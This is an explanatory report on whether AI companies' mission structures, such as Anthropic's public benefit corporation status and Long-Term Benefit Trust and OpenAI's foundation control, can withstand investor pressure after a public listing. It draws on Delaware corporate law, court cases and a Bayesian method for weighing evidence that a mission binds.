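# Public Listing and Investor Pressure as a Test of AI Labs' Mission Governance

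## Who owns, who votes and who decides in a company with a mission

OpenAI and Anthropic are American artificial intelligence (AI) companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Both say they exist to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and both raise large sums from investors who expect a return. Each has adopted a legal structure that, by its own account, lets its mission take priority over investors' returns when the two conflict. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI expects to do so in 2027. Whether these structures still protect the mission after a public listing depends on ordinary rules about who owns a company, who votes in it and who makes its decisions.

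### Shares, votes and directors

Someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of the company and receives a tenth of any profit it pays out. Each share usually carries one vote too, but a company can separate the votes from economic rights, such as the right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, describes two classes of shares that do this. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, have full economic rights and almost no votes. The single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no economic rights.

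Shareholders elect the directors, who form the board. The board chooses the chief executive, who hires everyone else. A shareholder who wants a product on sale by Christmas cannot order the launch, but can vote for directors who will appoint a chief executive willing to launch it.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and in their interest. A director who sells the company's office to a cousin at half price has breached it, and shareholders can sue. Lawyers disagree about how far directors of an ordinary company may put the public ahead of shareholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance, focuses instead on directors' incentives, noting that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Directors therefore have more reason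 to worry about neglecting the share price than about neglecting the public.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Since Anthropic's offering, a fund that thinks the company is too cautious can buy a stake on the Nasdaq exchange in an afternoon, where previously it would have needed a private deal.

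Such a fund may be an activist shareholder, meaning an investor who buys shares to change how a company is run. A typical activist might buy 5% of a retail chain, demand that it sell its property, and nominate rival candidates for the board if the directors refuse. That works only if the activist can win enough votes. Anthropic is a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. In such a company, an activist can persuade every other shareholder and still lose. Exchanges also exempt controlled companies from some governance rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent of management.

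### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The charter is the company's founding legal document and also creates its share classes. Anthropic's charter names its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Like any other company, a PBC has shareholders, and it can pay them dividends and list on an exchange.

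In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation (PBC) differs from an ordinary company. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their fiduciary duty by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a PBC would have had to consider more than the price.

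They might still have sold. A duty to balance interests does not require directors to put the mission first, and they have wide latitude in deciding how much weight to give each interest. (The rules on who may challenge their decision in Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, are discussed later.) Anthropic acknowledges that PBC status permits its directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone outside the company. It gives this lack of accountability as its reason for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake that elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors.

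Listed PBCs offer little precedent. They include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, the insurer Lemonade, and the software company Veeva Systems, which listed as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. All are far smaller than either AI company, and a business like Warby Parker's seldom has to choose between improving its quarterly results and preventing a public catastrophe.

The two companies came to the form from opposite directions. Anthropic started from the economics of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. People living downwind of a factory, for example, can't negotiate better terms with the company as its customers and suppliers can. Anthropic's founders expected AI to produce unusually large externalities, and they thought that law and custom had not yet adapted. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) write in *Anthropic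 Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders also wanted a structure that committed the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit. All three were Anthropic's outside counsel and helped design the Trust, so their account is informed but not independent.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. In 2025 it reorganised its business as a PBC, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) describes that conversion as paving the way for a listing, which chief executive Sam Altman had called the company's most likely path given the capital it needed. The PBC form thus opened an enterprise that had begun as a charity to shareholders, whereas at Anthropic it attached a public duty to a business.

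### Where safety and profit part

The conflict is easiest to see when a company has finished a model but not yet released it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive whose safety team wants more testing while the sales team wants the release. The company has promised delivery to customers and reserved the computing capacity to serve them. The chief financial officer sees a revenue shortfall coming that quarter. During the delay, the company keeps paying for that capacity, and a rival may launch first.

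The finance side and the safety side can both reason correctly and still disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the delay costs $1 billion in lost sales, and that the extra tests would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, such as the model helping someone spread a disease. The disaster would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. The company's expected saving from the tests is a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million, which is far less than the delay costs. If the directors consider only shareholders' money, they should release the model. If they also count the harm to outsiders, the expected saving rises to about $2.05 billion, so they should wait. The two answers differ because most of the harm would fall on people who were never the company's customers.

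Delaying a release could plausibly cost a company of Anthropic's size a billion dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45%, or roughly $5.2 billion, in three months. A billion dollars is about a fifth of that increase.

The situation is also real. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged chief executive Dario Amodei in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were concerned that, without the right safeguards, the model could help people create bioweapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models at the time.

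### The case that safety pays

Many people in the industry think this picture exaggerates the conflict, because an unsafe product loses customers and so a company that cares about profit will care about safety anyway. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that businesses pay for trust and reliability, and that much of what safety researchers study, such as whether a model follows instructions, also matters to business buyers. Kahn found some support for this at the software company Salesforce, where an executive said that clients in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Amodei also argued that a company that depends on advertising has a reason to make its product addictive, while one that sells to businesses does not.

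The second part of the argument is about influence. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led technically and commercially, because safety research needs the most advanced models and revenue pays for them. A successful company can also set a standard that rivals feel obliged to match, which Amodei called a "race to the top" in Time's *Inside Anthropic*.

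Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, its partners and its investors, and some of it has another explanation. Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to better performance at the tasks they care about, above all writing code. The harder problem is that "safety" covers both reliability for customers and protection for everyone else. A bank will pay extra for a model that keeps its information confidential and calculates correctly. But as a customer, it gains very little when the same model refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen. Competition can therefore make models very reliable without their price reflecting the harm they could do to people who aren't customers.

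Amodei also said in a February 2026 interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, 2026). Both companies' models have become more careful about dangerous questions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News republished, that she wondered whether this caution would last against competition from freely available Chinese models that answer anything.

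The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic holds that public benefit and commercial success are compatible in most day-to-day decisions and "often strongly synergistic". It does not expect the Trust to interfere in those decisions, because the Trust exists for extreme events. The argument that safety is good for business may therefore be right about nearly every decision an AI company makes, and a mission structure would still matter for the few exceptions. Timing adds to those exceptions. As Sharma points out, even a delay that protects the business in the long run can mean missing quarterly targets, and directors may face shareholders well before the delay proves worthwhile.

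### Where the two companies stand in December 2026

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it the option of going public after the SEC completed its review (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on June 8 and said it had not decided on timing, since some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

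Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26 and listed in November. OpenAI remains private, but its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Anyone can read Anthropic's share classes and voting rules in its filing, but OpenAI's draft is still confidential, and its finances reach the public largely through leaks. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the leaked figures often rest on measures that do not follow standard accounting. Anthropic's arrangements attract more detailed criticism partly because critics have more to read, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

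### Three kinds of investor pressure

Activist shareholders work through votes, which require a stake and a shareholder meeting, or through lawsuits, which require a claim that a court will hear. Their campaigns are usually public, and a company can write defenses against them into its charter. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* highlights Anthropic's warning to buyers that its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

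The share price can influence a company without a vote, through pay and confidence. Employees who hold shares lose money when the price falls, and may leave for a rival. Executives may start to doubt a policy that the market dislikes, even if no investor asks them to drop it. Mission status can also lower the price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because it is a PBC. Companies can respond to the market even before they list. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue rather than user growth. Both goals are commercial, so this shows the influence of a planned listing but not any harm to the mission.

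A company that must raise money soon may have to accept terms set by lenders and investors, such as a new director, a faster release schedule or a change to its charter. Its board may agree because the alternative is insolvency. A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes can defeat an activist every year but cannot make anyone lend the company money. OpenAI is currently under mild pressure of this kind. Forlini cites reports that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought, and that it expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. But it also has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source familiar with its finances, which would last nearly three years at that rate. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that it had about the same amount before its offering, against commitments to buy roughly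 $800 billion of computing power.

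## What would count as evidence that a mission binds

A mission binds when it leads a company to make a decision it would not have made on financial interest alone. Most decisions at an AI company can't show whether this happens, because safety and profit favour the same choice. Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News republished, that "the real test emerges" when public benefit becomes costly. Even a costly decision may show only that a company has conscientious leaders, not that its legal structure has any effect.

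### Sincerity, protection and enforcement

People who call a company's mission real may mean that its leaders sincerely believe in it (sincerity). They may mean that the company's governance structure protects those leaders, so that investors cannot remove a chief executive for being careful (protection). Or they may mean that the structure would enforce the mission against leaders who did not believe in it, by stopping or replacing a chief executive who put profit first (enforcement).

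Suppose a chief executive delays a profitable model because of a safety worry. If nobody objects, the delay is evidence only of sincerity. If large shareholders demand the release and try but fail to vote out the board, the delay is also evidence of protection. Evidence of enforcement would be directors or trustees stopping a chief executive who wants to release the model. Protection and enforcement can conflict, because a founder with most of the votes is safe from investors even after losing interest in the mission.

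Outsiders cannot observe motives directly. Posner and Vermeule, legal scholars writing about executive power in government, treat uncertainty about a leader's motives as the basic reason for limiting that leader's discretion. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) write that a ruler can make a promise credible either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break the promise. They found that a good record was seldom enough, because rulers short of money eventually broke their agreements. In 1604–05, for example, the English Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change such agreements, and government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

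North and Weingast argue that a ruler fighting for survival cares less about future reputation. By the same reasoning, a company's good conduct in a rich year is weak evidence of what it would do when it could not pay for its computers. An important difference is that Parliament represented wealthy people, who had a strong reason to enforce the new rules because they had their own money to protect. The people an AI company's mission is meant to benefit have no comparable seat, and depend on trustees or nonprofit directors to act for them.

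Legal documents show which powers those trustees and directors have, but *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) argues that no commitment made of rules is fully credible, because people can change rules. In its account, a commitment works by removing options or making them less attractive. Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids changes to certain other articles, but legislators could amend Article 79 itself. A reader of a company's charter therefore needs to know who can amend it and whether the people with powers under it have ever used them.

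### Five questions to ask of an event

The most useful evidence comes from governance events. A governance event is a dated, observable act by a board, trust, foundation, shareholder, court or regulator that shows who prevailed in a conflict. Five questions help to judge such an event, or a decision that a company announces itself:

1. Was the choice costly to investors?
2. Did someone with power want the opposite?
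3. Did a mission body act, or only the chief executive?
4. Would reputation, regulation or long-run profit explain the choice equally well?
5. Can outsiders verify what happened?

Sacrifice matters as evidence because people who only pretend to care about something will not usually give up much for it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if the sender fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds. A company ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, since breaking the promise would embarrass it. It takes on sunk costs when it pays for testing facilities at the start, and instalment costs when it agrees to continuing inspection. It pays reducible costs up front but may recover them later, as with spending on models whose workings are easier to interpret.

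Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with separating tied hands, which create a commitment, from sunk costs, which send a signal. Money a company has already spent on safety signals what its leaders want but does little to restrain them afterwards.

The cost also has to fall on investors. ABC News reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Keeping that promise would cost them a great deal, but the donation grows with the share price, so it gives the company no reason to forgo profit.

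A loss to investors also doesn't prove that the mission gained. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give it a board with a majority of independent directors, who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board's chair announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper covers.) Sánchez-Cuenca describes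 the underlying trade-off, in which giving a body more independence makes the commitment more credible but also makes the body more likely to use its power against those who granted it.

A choice shows who has power only if somebody powerful opposed it. The opponent could be a shareholder with enough votes to threaten the directors, a lender whose money the company needs, or the chief executive. Complaints from a fund with a tiny stake are a weak test.

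The mission bodies are the Trust at Anthropic and the Foundation at OpenAI. If the chief executive alone decides to be careful, that is evidence about the chief executive, and it may lose its value when that person leaves. Directors appointed by a mission body are an intermediate case between the chief executive and the body itself. Their vote is stronger evidence when they overrule management than when they approve its proposal.

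An ordinary business may also delay a product because a fault would embarrass it, a regulator would fine it, or customers would leave. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that a plan that everyone already has reason to follow involves no commitment. By that standard, if safety is usually good for business, most safe conduct is not evidence that a mission binds.

Anyone can check a shareholder vote in a securities filing, but what happened in a private meeting is harder to verify because the public usually hears about it from people who were there. The cost of a decision, such as delaying a product, can be just as hard to confirm, since only the company knows what it expected the product to earn.

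### How far one event should change a judgement

The answers to these questions feed into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an event is if the mission binds than if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the rule for using it:

**odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio**

Odds of 1:4 mean one chance that the mission binds for every four that it does not, a probability of 20%.

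Suppose an AI company finds a safety problem just before a release and delays the model for three months, which costs it $1 billion. Before the delay, an observer put the odds that the company's mission binds at 1:4, a probability of 20%. The observer estimates that a company with a binding mission would delay in 60% of such situations, and a company without one in 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds to 6:4, a probability of 60%.

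Then the observer learns that the company's largest customer had threatened to cancel its contract if the model was released with the fault. Almost any company would delay in that position, so the observer raises both estimates to 90%. The likelihood ratio is now 1, which means the delay no longer helps to tell one kind of company from the other, and the probability falls back to 20%.

| What the observer learns (invented figures) | Probability if the mission binds | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the mission binds |
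|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, with no commercial reason | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6:4 | 60% |
| Delay, with a partial commercial reason | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5:4 | 27% |
| Delay, with a sufficient commercial reason | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1:4 | 20% |
| Release on time, with no commercial reason to delay | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 1:9 | 10% |

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the event if the mission does not bind, because a mission can fail to bind in many ways. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017), a guide to explaining single cases, therefore recommends comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals. In its example, detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other plausible killer is a stranger, but much weaker if the other plausible killer is a bitter ex-spouse who could have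 planted it. For an AI company, an observer can investigate a specific rival such as "the delay was really about a customer", whereas "the mission doesn't bind" is too vague to investigate.

Fairfield and Charman also suggest that a researcher can report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting odds. With the ratio of 6 above, a reader who began at even odds would reach 86%, while a sceptic who began at 1:20 would reach only 23%. Their remaining disagreement would be about their starting odds, not about the delay. The numbers are partly arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman admit, and a rough range is often more honest than a single figure. Bennett (2022) argues in *A Seminal Achievement* that the benefit of the method is to make visible the judgements people were already making.

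Each claim needs its own ratio. If the chief executive in the example ordered the delay and met no resistance, the ratio of 6 applies to sincerity. The ratio for enforcement would be close to 1, because the trustees had no need to restrain the chief executive, whether or not they could have.

An observer also cannot simply multiply the ratios when the same chief executive delays a second model for the same reason. Multiplying two ratios of 6 would give 36, but an observer who already knows that the chief executive is cautious learns little from another cautious decision.

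### Where these judgements go wrong

A company can appear to make a sacrifice while giving up little. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested the four kinds of cost in experiments and found that each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and that reducible costs could do so even when they were low. An AI company might therefore win a good deal of trust by funding safety research that also improves its product. Its sacrifice should be measured as what it gave up minus what it expected to get back.

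Disclosure creates another bias. If safety and revenue conflict ten times inside a company, safety wins twice, and the company publicises only those two cases, outsiders see a perfect record. Leaks can bias the record in the other direction, since an employee whose warning managers ignored has more reason to call a journalist than one whose warning they followed. In both cases the observer has to estimate how likely the decision was to become public, as well as how likely the company was to make it.

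The most damaging error is to change the standard of evidence after seeing what a company does. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A company could cite its mission both for delaying a release, as caution, and for rushing one, as a way to keep a responsible developer ahead of reckless ones. If the mission can explain both equally well, neither is evidence that the mission binds. Critics make the same mistake when they call every delay publicity and every release greed.

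Governments have changed targets that were meant to bind them. Sánchez-Cuenca cites a 1985 American law that was supposed to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic cuts. Congress exempted important programmes and rewrote the schedule in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety measures for more powerful models. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision left "no commitments, only statements of intent". Morley and colleagues say that Anthropic sees the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". An experiment needs somebody to say in advance what result would count as failure.

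### Successes that nobody sees

Defenders of these structures can object that the method penalizes structures that work. If directors know that trustees could replace them, they may never propose anything the trustees would reject, so outsiders would have no conflict to score.

*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) makes this argument about the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices. Congress rarely held hearings about such agencies, and many observers concluded that it had lost control of them. Weingast and Moran replied that hearings are a "club behind the door", and that the better the threat works, the less often Congress has to use it. Rare hearings are therefore consistent with both firm control and no control.

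This is a good reason not to assume that a quiet trust is powerless, but it does not make silence evidence of power. The political scientist Terry Moe answered that such theories show how hidden control could work but do not prove that it exists. Silence may even be slight evidence against a trust's power. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of five years without a public clash is 80% if trustees can restrain management and 95% if they cannot. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, which would lower someone's estimate that the trustees can restrain management from 50% to 46%. Fried and Reiter report that Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. Outsiders therefore had little idea who would win a public dispute.

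To solve this problem, Weingast and Moran looked at what happened when the overseers changed. Only two of the six senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee in 1977 had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score on a liberal group's voting index fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The new members then opposed the consumer campaigns their predecessors had encouraged. From 1964 to 1976, the mix of cases the FTC brought had also followed the subcommittee's scores, which suggests that the senators had influence even when they held few hearings.

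Outsiders could apply the same test to an AI company by comparing its decisions before and after its trustees or directors change. The results would be less certain than for the FTC, which brings many cases. An AI company makes only a few major releases a year, and the market may change between them. Internal records disclosed in lawsuits could provide some of the missing evidence. An email showing that an executive dropped a profitable plan because they expected the trustees to object would be good evidence of enforcement, even though the trustees never voted.

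## What Delaware law lets investors demand

Lawsuits could reveal internal records that outsiders lack, but only if someone has the right to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so that right depends largely on sections 362 to 367 of the state's General Corporation Law. These sections allow directors to put the mission first but do little to require it. Investors can sue over how directors balance the mission against other interests, but the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot.

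### The duty to balance

The current statute, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Supporting local theatre would qualify, as would developing AI responsibly. Section 365 requires the board to balance the named benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

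The statute does not set weights for the three interests. Whichever interest they favour, directors have met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose directors must choose between releasing a model now and delaying it for more tests at a cost of $1 billion. If they read the safety team's findings, have no private deal that depends on the launch and can give a sensible reason for their choice, the law protects them whether they release or delay.

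Very few decisions would fail the "sound judgment" condition. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, interpreted it in July 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judge compared the condition to the test for corporate waste, which requires a plaintiff to show that the company received nothing for what it gave. Owning shares does not normally make a director conflicted. Directors who would lose money if a launch were delayed can still count as disinterested when they vote on the launch.

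A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then reports facts against those standards and assesses its own success. A company's charter or bylaws can require it to publish the statement or use an outside certifier, but the statute does not. An AI company could set an objective of 50 safety papers, publish 60 and report a success without mentioning a model it released too early.

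### Who may sue, and with how many shares

Section 365 also says that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims might be able to sue the company for negligence, as they could sue any company. They could not sue the directors for balancing badly, and nobody outside the company could use the statute to stop the release beforehand. (State attorneys general have powers over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but those come from charity law.)

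Shareholders can sue over the balance if, on the day they file, they together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, holding shares worth at least $2 million is also enough, which is a lower threshold than 2% if the company's market value is above $100 million.

| Company (invented values) | Value of 2% of the shares | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
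| Listed, worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Private, worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Anthropic is far above the $100 million mark. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its offering and an accompanying private sale. At the offer price of $83, the threshold is therefore:

**$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 whole shares**

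At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, the threshold was 22,495 shares. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 241 people who each bought 100 shares at the offer price, for $8,300 a person, would have had enough. While OpenAI stays private, its investors need 2% of the shares to sue. A listing would open these suits to thousands more people.

The 2% threshold is still an extra hurdle. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding at ordinary companies for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. Derivative plaintiffs must also have owned shares at the time of the decision they challenge, so a campaigner could not buy shares after a reckless release and then bring a derivative suit over it. On a plain reading, even Anthropic's Trust falls short of the threshold, because its single Class T share is far less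 than 2% of the total and has no economic value. But the Trust has a stronger remedy, because it can remove directors.

In an analysis of both companies' governance, jeanne-s raises the more basic objection that the only people able to sue over a neglected mission have strong financial reasons not to. That is true of most investors, but not all. A group of safety campaigners could afford $2 million of shares. An index fund that owns a slice of every large company might lose more on its other holdings in an AI disaster than it gained from one AI company's early release. Either could sue, but to win it would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, which is much harder than qualifying to sue.

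### The vote to leave

Delaware created the PBC form in 2013. Until 2020, a company needed a two-thirds shareholder vote to abandon PBC status. Amendments that year removed this requirement, so the ordinary rule for changing a charter now applies. The board must propose the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

In a company with 1,000 votes, the number needed to drop the mission thus fell from 667 to 501, and the number needed to keep it rose from 334 to 500. The new rule matters even more where one holder has a majority, because a holder with 50.1% of the votes can now approve dropping the mission alone, but would have needed about a third of everybody else's votes under the old rule. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% on general matters through their Class F share, so any further obstacle has to come from the company's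 board or charter, not the statute.

The amendments also made it easier for companies to become PBCs. Gibson Dunn notes that they ended a supermajority requirement for conversion and a special right for shareholders to demand that a court value their shares. Veeva Systems converted the following year. Companies may be more willing to adopt a mission if they can easily drop it later, but that also makes the mission a weaker commitment.

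Two other changes in 2020 favoured directors. Legislators extended the minimum shareholding to every kind of suit over the balance. They also established that directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith merely by failing to strike that balance, unless the charter provides otherwise. Most charters already exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders who proved that a board had ignored the mission might win a court order but no damages.

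### When a rich bid arrives

The PBC form matters most when directors want to turn down money. Even at an ordinary company, courts seldom second-guess informed, disinterested directors, a principle known as the business judgment rule. A board that delays a product for safety can nearly always argue that the delay protects the company's reputation. But when a buyer offers more than the directors believe the shares will ever be worth, they can't easily describe a refusal as good for shareholders.

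In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), a cosmetics company's board had favoured a friendly buyer, partly to protect holders of the company's debt. Delaware's Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. This *Revlon* duty applies when directors sell control of a company.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, a classified-advertising company that was not for sale. The auction site eBay owned 28.4% of it, and Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned the rest. The two men ran Craigslist largely as a community service and charged for very few advertisements. To stop eBay from changing that culture after their deaths, they adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to build a larger stake. The Court of Chancery struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could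 not defend a policy meant to avoid increasing the company's value for shareholders.

Newmark and Buckmaster lost in court even though they held a controlling stake in Craigslist. A controlling stake can stop a hostile bidder, but the other shareholders may still be able to sue over how the controllers use it. The two men would have had a much better defence if Craigslist had been a public benefit corporation (PBC) with community service named in its charter.

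Stavros Gadinis gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, which shows the same pressure on a board with no controlling shareholder. Gadinis thinks the law forced the directors to accept so high an offer. *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome* (2022), a commentary published by Columbia Law School, disagrees and calls the directors "shockingly near-sighted". It argues that a Delaware board may refuse any offer, whether because it expects the shares to be worth more or because the buyer would harm the community.

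According to the National Law Review, however, directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so also serves shareholders. Twitter's board could therefore have refused the $44 billion offer if it believed the company was worth more, but not because of harm to public debate alone.

The board does not seem to have wanted to refuse on those grounds. Twitter's chief executive told staff that the directors compared the price with the company's intrinsic value, according to *What Musk's Twitter Deal Means for Stakeholder Capitalism* (2022). *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) concludes that Twitter's leaders disregarded employees and the company's own mission statements and considered only shareholders and themselves. *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals* (Petrucci and Subramanian, 2024) finds this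 typical, as companies often consider employees and communities in everyday business but hardly ever in mergers and acquisitions. If so, PBC status would have given Twitter's directors a legal reason to refuse Musk but would not have made them want to.

### What the first court test protected

Until July 2026 no court had ruled on how the *Revlon* duty applied to a PBC. *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* settled part of the question. It involved MPower Financing, which lends to international students in the United States. In January 2025 MPower was about to breach a debt condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two investment funds, which already owned 25.5% of its ordinary shares and about $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million in new financing. In return they wanted the option to convert the old debt into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had paid $15.50 a share in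 2021. Full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company.

Holders of more than half the shares objected and demanded a vote. MPower's chief executive and its lawyers also recommended one, but the company never held one. A committee of three independent directors looked for other offers and approved the deal. Shareholders with about 30% of the stock sued.

The judge dismissed the case. He held that PBC directors have no duty to seek only the highest price, because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. The plaintiffs had challenged the committee's search for better offers, which concerned those financial interests, but had not properly challenged how it considered students or the mission. They also weakened their case by conceding that the committee was independent and had not been grossly negligent. The judge did not decide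 whether courts should review sales of PBCs more closely than other decisions by asking whether the directors struck a reasonable balance. Gibson Dunn warns that the ruling may be open to appeal and that a better-prepared complaint could present a harder case.

Corporate lawyers mostly welcomed the decision. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, write that it should give boards significant protection and flexibility. Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Trust, and Anthropic's registration statement lists the three lawyers' firm, Wilson Sonsini, as the company's counsel. Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery*, reports that another firm describes the directors' protection as a "statutory business judgment rule".

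The protection helps directors who do not care about the mission just as much. In the MPower case, it shielded a deal that gave lenders control of the company when it was short of cash, even though most of its shareholders objected. The deal may have saved MPower's lending to students, but the court did not have to decide whether it did.

Critics therefore say that the form lets a company pursue a mission but does not require it to. The investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* argues that a PBC charter does almost nothing to hold a company to its mission once the mission becomes costly. It recommends a veto that the board cannot quietly remove, and control by a body that would not profit from a sale. In a paper on OpenAI whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that Delaware wrote the statute for businesses that were adding a purpose. He says three of its mechanisms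 do not work as intended at an organisation that began with a mission and adopted the form to legitimise profit.

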